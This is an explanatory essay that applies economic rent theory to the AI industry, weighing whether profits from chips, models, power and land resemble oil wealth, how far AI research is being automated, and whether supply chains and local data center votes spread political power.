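In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo explained why some farmland earns rent year after year, and his reasoning also fits oil. Suppose buyers want more oil than two good fields can supply, so a third, poorer field has to produce as well. Costs, including an ordinary return on investment, are $10 a barrel at the best field, $40 at the next and $70 at the poorest. Nobody will pump oil from the poorest field for less than $70, so the price has to reach $70, and all three owners sell at that price. The best field earns a scarcity rent of $60 a barrel, the middle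 one earns $30, and the poorest earns none.

Competition can't remove this rent, because a newcomer would have to open a field at least as poor as the poorest one and so couldn't undercut anybody. The rent could still shrink if people wanted less oil. If two fields were enough to meet demand, the price might fall to $40, leaving the best field with $30 of rent and the middle one with none.

The English economist Alfred Marshall used the term "quasi-rent" for income from things that people make, such as machines. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training an AI model, which then costs $1 per unit of work to run. Nobody else has anything as good, so the company charges $5 and sells 100 million units a month, earning $400 million a month above running costs. Then a rival releases an equal model. Either company can win customers by cutting its price, and any sale above $1 is worth making, so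 the price falls toward $1. The $1 billion doesn't stop the price cuts, because the company has already spent it.

| An equal rival arrives after | Earned above running costs | Left after paying for training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $0.8 billion | –$0.2 billion |
| 6 months | $2.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 24 months | $9.6 billion | $8.6 billion |

Some of a quasi-rent therefore repays the original investment. Nobody would train a model if they expected to sell it for $1 from the first day, so in the long run prices have to cover training too, unless someone else pays for it. A company might give its model away because it sells the compute to run it. Competition wears away only the profit beyond these costs.

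### Chips and data centers

The largest profits in AI currently come from chips. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and operating income of $77.5 billion. It kept about 67 cents of every dollar after paying for manufacturing, research and overheads. Data centers accounted for about 93 percent of sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

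Nvidia's high profit is a quasi-rent, meaning competition can wear it away, because nature doesn't limit the supply of chip designs. Nvidia already has rivals. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose by about 65 percent in a single quarter to roughly 800,000, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the next quarter. A fall of that size could have many causes, and the margin would still be very high.

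But a rival with an equally good chip design may not find a factory with room to make it. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that factory capacity is now the main limit on AI's growth. They cite estimates for one of the most advanced production processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. AI chips took 9 percent of that process's output in 2025 and are projected to take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have contracts for several years of output from TSMC and memory-chip makers, which a newcomer couldn't match quickly. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter.

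TSMC and the memory makers earn quasi-rents too, because companies can build more factories but need years to do it. TSMC also seems to charge less than its customers would pay. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think it does this deliberately to help the market grow and collect more revenue later. Meanwhile, part of the value of the scarce capacity goes to whoever holds a contract for it. If TSMC raised its prices, profits could move from Nvidia to TSMC without making AI as a whole less profitable.

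A few companies dominate data centers. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure, meaning computers that businesses rent over the internet. But customers do move between providers. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) found that Google had gained three percentage points of market share in a year while Amazon had lost three, and that Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time.

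Rental prices for older chips are better evidence about excess profits than market share is. A three-year-old chip normally earns less once faster ones are available. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rental prices for Nvidia's older Hopper chips were rising instead. That suggests data center owners were profiting from a shortage, which new chips and data centers should eventually end.

For now, the compute shortage helps owners of compute at the expense of companies that need it. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity booked in advance. The third quarter also included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without those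 charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, so the shortage reduced its profits but can't explain the whole loss.

OpenAI also paid large sums to its largest supplier of compute, Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, which show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

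### Models

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect model developers to keep little of the value they create, because their suppliers are monopolists and their customers can switch to competitors. A business may only need to change a setting to send its requests to a different AI model, whereas someone who quits Facebook loses touch with friends who stay. On this view, most of the benefit goes to users, who pay much less for AI than it is worth to them.

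AI prices have fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study of five tests of mathematics, science and games, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

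Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. This pattern is consistent with a quasi-rent.

But falling prices don't necessarily mean falling profits, because the cost of running a model falls too. If the model in the example became 13 times cheaper both to buy and to run, it would sell for 38 cents and cost 8 cents to run. The company would still keep about 80 percent of each dollar of sales. One reader of the Epoch AI summary also pointed out that AI companies have used investors' money to sell at a loss, so some of the price cuts may be subsidies.

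List prices have fallen much more slowly than the prices Epoch AI tracked. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared 21,024 posted prices with a measure of each model's ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given level of ability fell by about 40 percent a year, though the estimate is uncertain and a fall of 10 percent would also fit the data. Zhu tracked prices across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score.

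More importantly, Zhu found that the fall came mostly from companies releasing better models at similar prices. They rarely cut the price of an existing model. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was none from January to July 2026. So a developer can keep charging about the same amount per unit of text, as long as it keeps paying to train better models.

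A developer has only a few months before an equal rival appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with a given score to the release of each open-weight model that equaled it. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Amazon's Ergo was 175, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64. Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind in 2024, so the gap shows no clear trend. In the example, the developer loses money with a two-month lead and makes a good profit with a six-month lead.

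The lag also depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in computer security than Raschka found for the best open model overall. But open models are now good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

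Customers have nevertheless been slow to switch to cheaper open models. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models took about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. That finding predates the strongest open models, but the price gap was already very large. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model when they wrote, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They argue that open models limit what leading companies can charge. If so, the limit was very high, since many customers paid more than 20 times as much.

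Even those prices didn't produce profits like Nvidia's. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 10 percent in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). AI companies do earn quasi-rents from their models, but they spend most of them on training and compute.

### Applications

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the rest of the value to go to businesses that learn to use AI well. Organizations often lack the ability to rearrange their work. A tax authority, for instance, can already use AI to look for fraud, but it must legally justify every adverse decision and let people appeal, and a better model does little to speed up those steps. Starting in 2009, the United States spent $27 billion on digitizing hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day filling them in.

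A company that reorganizes its work around AI before its competitors do earns a quasi-rent, a temporary extra profit. Once competitors copy it, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. This income is very unlike oil money because it is spread over many businesses and depends on people who know how those businesses work. That could change if AI becomes able to reorganize businesses itself.

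### Why the profits might last

Model developers have several possible defenses, and size is probably the strongest. Training costs the same however many customers a company has. In the example, a single company selling a billion units must charge $2 a unit to cover $1 billion in training costs and $1 a unit in running costs. If two companies each train a model and sell half as much, both must charge $3. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They also note that Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite almost unlimited money. The market might therefore end up with only two or three leading developers, which would find it easier to keep prices high.

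Data could help the leading AI company stay ahead. More searches made Google's results better, which attracted more searches, and Microsoft never caught up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI companies can repeat this, because the most useful data often stays with the customer, whose contract usually forbids the developer from training on it. They make an exception for coding, where a developer may learn a lot from how people use its product. In an extreme case, a model could improve itself, and the leader's advantage would grow even without customers' data.

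Switching suppliers may also be harder than changing a setting. Brookings reports that when OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications needed expensive alterations. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that a lead on tests loses half its value in six to 12 months, whereas switching costs persist. Recent events only partly support this. Axios reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, so OpenAI's earlier lead hadn't locked in the market. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Businesses seem ready to spend more with whichever company has the better model, even if few abandon a supplier altogether.

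Companies may also stop selling access to their best models. Raschka's figures cover only models that the public can use, and a developer may reach the same score in private much earlier. It could then use the model to design drugs or write software, and sell those instead. An open-weight model released 64 days after the public version would not end this advantage. Because of this risk, Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that middle-sized countries jointly fund an open model, one or two steps behind the best, so that they always have an alternative.

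Long-term contracts for chips and power can also keep rivals out, but they bind the buyer too. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals in Anthropic's filing to sell shares, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of them by value. These contracts will be a great advantage if compute stays scarce, but if it becomes cheap, Anthropic will pay more than newcomers for years.

### Rents on land, power and minerals

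Even if competition brought the price of models and chips down to cost, data centers would still need electricity and land, and robots would need metals. As with Ricardo's oil fields, suppose there are three sites. A unit of computing costs $10 at the one beside a hydroelectric dam, $40 at the second, and $70 at the third, which has only expensive power. If customers need all three, the price must reach $70, so the best site earns a rent of $60 a unit, whoever makes the best model. Competition between AI companies helps the landowner rather than reducing this rent, because more companies bid for the site.

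If competition shifts profits from software to resources such as land and mineral deposits, it may not remove the danger. Software is quite unlike oil, but these resources share several of oil's properties. They can't move abroad, and in many countries the state owns what lies underground. A country with cheap electricity and valuable minerals could therefore become more of a rentier state as AI became cheaper.

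It is uncertain how large these rents would be. Companies can build power stations and open mines, so many high prices would last only until new supply arrived. Engineers can also get more out of existing resources. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Only inputs that nobody can reproduce or replace would earn a lasting scarcity rent, and it is hard to predict which inputs those will be.

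### Public income without any rent

The political argument may hold even without rents. Any large income that doesn't depend on people working (non-labor revenue) could free a government from needing its citizens' taxes, as oil money does.

In a country where machines do nearly all the work and competition holds every company to an ordinary return of 5 percent, machines and buildings worth $2 trillion would earn $100 billion a year. A government that taxed this income at 25 percent would collect $25 billion. None of the income would be rent, since investors would put their money elsewhere if they earned less, yet the government could collect the tax even if no citizen had a job. More competition between the companies wouldn't make the government depend more on citizens' work.

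This matters more to Drago and Laine's argument than whether Anthropic or Nvidia stays profitable. But their argument requires automation to go very far, because the American government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on employment.

A government that depended on taxing ordinary returns would also be weaker than a ruler funded by oil. Oil owners will keep pumping even if the state takes most of the rent, but investors will stop replacing machines if taxes leave them too little. Because the government would need their investment, they could demand courts, stable laws and a say in how it spends money. Citizens who owned no capital might gain nothing from those demands.

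### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful data would be accounts for each model, showing what it cost to train and what it earned each month until its developer retired it. Company totals don't show this. Sacra warns, for example, that Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute isn't a gross margin, because the compute figure includes more than the cost of serving customers. If a model kept earning high margins for a year or more after an equally capable open-weight model appeared, competition would be weaker than we would infer from falling prices.

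Researchers would also need the prices customers actually pay. Zhu had to use list prices because discounts for large customers are mostly secret. To tell whether switching costs matter, researchers would need figures on how much business a developer loses when a rival overtakes it.

If Nvidia still keeps 67 cents of every dollar once chip factories catch up with demand, its profits must come from something more durable than the shortage. Comparing the price of land that has a large power connection with the price of similar land without one would show whether rents are moving to sites.

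None of these figures would measure how much governments still need their citizens. To measure that, public accounts would have to separate revenue that depends on wages, including taxes on what workers buy, from revenue that would continue without wages. The share that doesn't depend on wages could rise even while AI companies' margins fell.

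## Does AI wealth depend on continuous innovation?

An oil state can leave a field untouched for ten years and still sell the oil, but an AI model left unused for that long would be almost worthless to its developer. This is because AI profits are mostly quasi-rents, temporary profits that rivals compete away. Some skeptics think the need to keep building better models makes AI wealth safer for citizens than oil wealth, because people are needed to invent them.

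### Why innovation might protect people

A ruler who needs innovation has selfish reasons to provide schools, some free speech and reliable courts. A government can't tell which children will grow up to design chips, so it has to teach millions to get a few thousand designers. Researchers do better work when they can read foreign papers and disagree with their superiors. Investors avoid ten-year projects in countries where an official might seize the results. Drago and Laine accept that these incentives work today, and note that even the Chinese Communist Party has reasons to allow some freedoms for the sake of science and startups.

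But "some freedoms" may not include much political power. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and Chinese companies now build AI models only months behind the best American ones. Both countries educated their scientists well without letting citizens vote the government out. The need for innovation seems to lead governments to educate people more reliably than it leads them to share power. Omanis got roughly the same deal, with schooling but little power.

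There are also few inventors. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $3.2 million per employee. Its staff are roughly 3 in every 100,000 American workers, whereas oil employed 2 to 3 percent of the labor force in the Arab oil states of the 1980s. Anthropic's suppliers employ many more people, but a good number live abroad.

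### How much AI companies reinvest

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $4.1 billion on training. The compute to serve customers cost another $2.7 billion. If the company had stopped training, it could have kept up to 40 cents of each dollar of revenue before salaries and other costs, but only until its customers left for better models.

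Later figures combine the costs of training and serving models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives totals for the first half of 2026 from Anthropic's October filing to sell shares. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss as $10.9 billion. That implies costs of $20.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock-based pay.

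| | Revenue | Costs counted | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion (training only) | $0.91 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion (all compute and infrastructure) | $0.55 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $9.9 billion (all compute and infrastructure) | $0.58 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion (all costs) | $2.60 |
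| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $20.9 billion (all costs except stock pay) | $2.09 |

OpenAI is clearly not earning enough economic rent to live on. Its adjusted loss grew by $0.8 billion in a quarter when its revenue rose by almost half, and investors are covering that loss.

Anthropic is a harder case. In the first half of 2025 it spent about $2 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent only 55 cents, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, their first surplus. If serving customers took 25 to 40 cents of each dollar in the third quarter, which is a guess, then training and research took another 18 to 33 cents, not counting researchers' salaries. That is a large share of revenue, but a drug company might spend a similar share on research.

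The share fell mainly because revenue grew 14-fold in a year, and it could rise again if sales growth slows. Suppose training takes 25 cents of each dollar of revenue and its cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of training a leading model has done since 2016. If revenue grew by half each year, training would take 40 cents after one year, 64 cents after two, and more than the company's entire revenue after three. To avoid this, the company would need sales to grow about as fast as training costs, or it would have to stop keeping up with the leading models.

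Anthropic's prices are already under some pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5 percent of second-quarter revenue. If a company stopped improving its model, its income from that model would probably fall much faster, because customers would leave as well.

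Chips hold their value longer than models do. Companies spread a chip's purchase price over the years they expect to use it, so $10 billion of chips costs $2 billion a year over five years and $3.3 billion a year over three. The big technology companies disagree about how long that period should be. In 2025 Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some of its servers, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry objected that Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years.

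Burry may be right, but companies keep using old chips after better ones appear, and rents on Nvidia's older Hopper chips have recently been rising. Anthropic is also planning around a five-year period. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company will pay $125.2 billion, excluding interest, under five-year leases for dedicated data centers, or about $25 billion a year.

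### Oil fields need investment too

An oil owner can't be as idle as the objection implies. As a field empties, the pressure underground drops and less oil comes up. The International Energy Agency, in *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025), found that output from conventional oil fields past their peak falls by 5.6 percent a year on average, a rate that would halve it in about 12 years. Shale output would fall much faster without investment, by more than 35 percent in the first year and another 15 percent in the second.

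The agency also found that nearly 90 percent of investment in oil and gas production since 2019 has only made up for declining fields. Total investment was about $570 billion in 2025, so roughly $510 billion of it went to keeping production level. World oil output sells for about $2.5 trillion a year at $70 a barrel. The industry therefore has to reinvest about 20 cents of each dollar of oil revenue to maintain production, and less if gas revenue is counted. This is within the range guessed above for Anthropic's training, but an oil company that reinvests can be far more confident of having something to sell next year.

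The oil states that inspired the theory can sustain their wealth with much less effort. Output from the largest onshore fields in the Middle East declines by less than 2 percent a year, so a ruler there could neglect a field for decades. The comparison between AI and oil is weakest for these countries, where the evidence for a political resource curse is strongest.

Shale and deepwater oil are closer to AI than conventional oil is, because they need advanced technology and constant spending. But a need for innovation protects a country's citizens only if they do the innovating, and a government with enough money can often buy innovation from abroad. Equatorial Guinea's oil lies under the sea, and American companies brought in the engineers and equipment to extract it, so the president had no reason to educate his citizens.

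### Wealth that people make

Another version of the objection is that a resource curse requires a windfall, and AI wealth isn't one. Oil was already in the ground, whereas today's chips exist only because people spent decades improving them. An April 2026 LessWrong essay on a "compute curse" tried to answer this objection.

In some oil-exporting countries, the oil industry draws workers and capital away from factories and farms. The essay argues that steadily cheaper compute has had a similar effect. Companies could count on next year's computers being faster, so they released bloated software instead of paying engineers to make it efficient. Talented people went into software rather than biology or materials science, and universities taught students to use ready-made tools instead of fundamentals. AI researchers then put their effort into ever larger models rather than methods that might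 have needed less compute.

Although people make compute, the writer argues that its growth was hard to avoid. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes what engineers achieved. But the writer suspects that any civilization like ours would have achieved it, so everyone else could treat faster chips much like a gift of nature.

This answer works for a software company that waited for better chips, but it is less convincing for governments, because chipmakers still had to pay and keep thousands of skilled engineers, who could refuse to work. The essay is also about misdirected talent and investment rather than accountability, and its writer calls it speculation. One reader replied that wasteful software makes sense when engineers' time is scarce and compute is plentiful, but agreed that software has taken too many people from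 other fields.

The political argument depends mainly on whether the people who produce wealth can withhold their work, and much less on whether that wealth was found or made. AI researchers can withhold their work today, as long as nobody else can do their jobs.

### When AI does the research

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help. The agents completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to customers.

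The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be more than half a million dollars over a year of 220 working days. Some of the money a company reinvests in research therefore already pays for AI, and OpenAI can buy more of it without having to train or retain more staff.

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, less than ten months later, models would complete tasks that take a skilled person a month half the time.

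Neither set of figures shows that a laboratory could run without people. OpenAI's researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage. Much of research is choosing which problem to work on and noticing when a promising result is wrong, and both are hard to score. A researcher who delegates half of the small tasks may also become more valuable, since each decision directs more work. But the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, so this stage could be short.

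Competition also gives companies a reason to shorten the period in which they need people to innovate. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company has built its business plan on AI that improves AI, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. The need to keep innovating is pushing companies to find a way of innovating without people, though it was supposed to make companies depend on them, and those under the most pressure have the strongest reason to succeed.

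Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in every field. If Reed is right, many kinds of work outside AI might still need people, whose wages the government could tax. But this wouldn't restore the protection that innovation was supposed to provide. An AI company only has to stay ahead of its rivals, and automated research could achieve that even if the company's models never became able to do other work, such as running a hospital.

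Investors would still want secure property, but a government could keep honest courts for them while closing its universities. Whether free inquiry would survive is harder to predict. Automated researchers, like human ones, have to find and report errors, but a company could let them argue freely on its own computers without giving anyone outside the same freedom.

### Signs that companies still need researchers

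Researchers' pay would be a good early indicator of whether AI is replacing them. If AI makes each researcher more useful, companies should compete harder for them and pay should rise. If AI is replacing them, pay and hiring should fall at the leading companies while their models keep improving as quickly as before. A fall in hiring alone would be ambiguous, since a company short of money might also cut staff.

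A company could test this more directly by giving similar research projects to teams with different numbers of people but the same compute. If the small teams did as well as the large ones, most researchers would have lost their leverage, whatever their current salaries. The test would need to run for months, because an agent that completes every assigned task might still spend a year pursuing the wrong idea.

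The clearest evidence on whether AI companies must keep reinvesting would come from a leading company that stopped training new models and relied on income from its existing ones. If its revenue held up for years, owning a model would be more like owning an oil field than the skeptics think.

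## Do the chip and energy supply chains spread power?

An AI company that no longer needed researchers would still need chips, electricity and buildings. The people who supply these might be able to disrupt production, which hardly anyone in an oil state can do. Oil money weakens citizens partly because so few of them help to earn it. If far more people help to produce AI wealth, it would not weaken citizens in this way.

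### Enclaves and linkages

An enclave economy is an export industry with few ties to local workers and suppliers. The economist Albert Hirschman called such ties linkages in *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). An industry has backward linkages to the businesses it buys from and forward linkages to those that use its products. A car factory that buys local steel has a backward linkage to the steel mill. Hirschman later added fiscal linkages, in which the state taxes an industry and spends the money elsewhere. Many oil states have few linkages other than fiscal ones.

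In Angola, for example, oil made up roughly a third of the economy and more than 90 percent of exports in the 2010s, but employed only about 1 in 100 workers. On those figures, each oil worker accounted for nearly 50 times as much output as the average worker in the rest of the economy. Most of the oil lies under the sea, and foreign companies brought in much of the equipment. The country had one small refinery, so it exported crude oil and imported most of its gasoline. Angola's farmers and teachers could have gone on strike for months without costing the government much oil revenue.

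AI has much stronger forward linkages, since businesses of every kind buy it. Hirschman valued such linkages because they encourage new businesses that hire people. But a company may buy AI to employ fewer people, so AI's forward linkages can remove jobs.

The AI industry also buys a lot from other industries, but many of its suppliers are abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that chips are the most expensive item in an AI data center and that mostly Asian firms run the factories that make them. A town that hosts a data center may sell it little more than land, power and construction work.

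### From lithography machine to data center

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the tiny circuits of advanced chips on silicon. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, the other four of the five largest toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the United States and Tokyo Electron from Japan. They mostly make equipment for other steps, so none of them could replace ASML. Chip factories also need light-sensitive chemicals called photoresists, and Japan produces roughly 90 percent of them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI’s Economic Winners*.

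Nvidia or one of its rivals designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC, makes it. The chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. Other companies build these units into servers, which go into a data center with its own cooling and a very large power connection.

| Step | Companies able to do it at scale | Countries | Recent market share |
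|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1: ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| AI chip design | About 4 outside China: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia 86% |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% |
| Advanced packaging | 1, plus smaller rivals: TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC close to 90% |
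| Large gas turbines for power | 3: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power | United States, Germany, Japan | Most of the market together |
| Cloud data centers | Many, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Mostly United States | 67% for the top three |

The shares for chip design and packaging come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and the share for advanced manufacturing comes from Epoch AI. TSMC's lead is smaller if older kinds of chip are included. It took a record 72.5 percent of all contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and the Chinese company SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

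The memory shares are revenue estimates for the same quarter from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), and add up to 101 percent because of rounding. Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean news report, cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK hynix $7.6 billion. The same three companies still supply almost the whole market.

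Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The shares in the table give memory a score of about 3,900. Akimitsu gives packaging 8,100, but cloud computing only 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. The steps closest to the customer are therefore the most competitive, while the machines and materials at the start of the chain come from very few places.

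### How many people the chain employs

At the end of 2024 ASML employed about 44,000 people and TSMC more than 80,000, while Nvidia had about 36,000 in early 2025. TSMC's staff make up less than 1 percent of Taiwan's workforce, a share similar to that of oil workers in Angola, but they would be harder to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a chip factory needs service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustments to its processes. Equatorial Guinea could bring in American crews to pump its oil, but no outside crew could simply take over TSMC's most advanced factories.

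Some of these workers have gained from the AI boom. In September 2025 the union at SK hynix won a deal that gives staff 10 percent of the company's operating profit, with no upper limit. Samsung's workers had less success with their first strike in July 2024, and the company reported no loss of production. Even the SK hynix deal gave other Koreans no more influence.

Data centers employ far fewer people once construction ends. Virginia has more of them than any other American state, and a 2024 study by its legislature's audit commission found that about 1,500 people worked on a site at the busiest stage of construction. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet needed about 50, roughly half of them contractors. A thousand such buildings would employ 50,000 people, or about 3 in every 10,000 American workers.

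Builders and electricians therefore have most of their leverage before a data center opens. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States is short of skilled construction workers, which gives them some leverage now. But a data center can run for years after they leave, so their leverage lasts only while companies keep building. A data center's permanent workforce is much like that of an oil enclave.

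### What export controls show

The United States makes few of the most advanced chips itself, but it has kept many of them out of China. Since October 2022 it has required licenses to export the best AI chips there. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, so TSMC has to follow them too. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. The United States has also used chip licenses in its dealings with the Gulf states.

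The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the lack of leading-edge chips has slowed China's training of frontier models at scale. But China also controls choke points, steps that everyone needs and few can perform. It dominates the mining and processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and has restricted their export to put pressure on the United States. Neither Washington nor Beijing controls everything it needs for AI, unlike a ruler with an oil field, who controls most of what is needed to earn income from it.

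This leverage has limits. Chinese developers still release open models only months after the best American ones, and SMIC's revenue grew by 20 percent in one quarter. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly reversed itself on restricting the chip trade, and argues that a country has some alternative for most parts of the AI stack if its government plans ahead. A choke point may give a government leverage for years, but probably not for as long as a large oil reserve would.

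More importantly, a foreign government's leverage may do nothing for citizens. If an American president stopped answering to voters, the Netherlands could in principle cut off ASML's machines and spare parts. But the Dutch government would have to risk a great deal for people who can't vote for it, and it would more likely use the threat to protect Dutch trade or security. Even when other countries do cut off a ruler's income, citizens may not gain power. International sanctions cut off most of Iraq's oil income in the early 1990s, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power and Iraqis gained no say in how he governed.

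Choke points also encourage governments to take control of companies, as the Dutch government did in 2025 with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Cross-border supply chains therefore make it harder for one state to dominate the others, but they don't oblige any state to listen to its people.

### What the local votes show

Residents have more direct influence over data centers, because a company can't hide a building that uses as much power as a city. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that wanted limits won 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review requirement for industrial projects.

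*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or opposed them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped developers or expressed support for them. Nine of the 40 measures were only advisory. Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes earlier in the year.

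Some measures let residents bargain as well as refuse. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power, or use over half a million gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, requires developers of the largest data centers to offer financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. A town that can approve data centers with conditions may gain more than one that bans them.

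The votes also reflect a wider movement. Ohio held 21 of the 41. In one poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In July, New York's governor stopped permits statewide for up to a year for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*).

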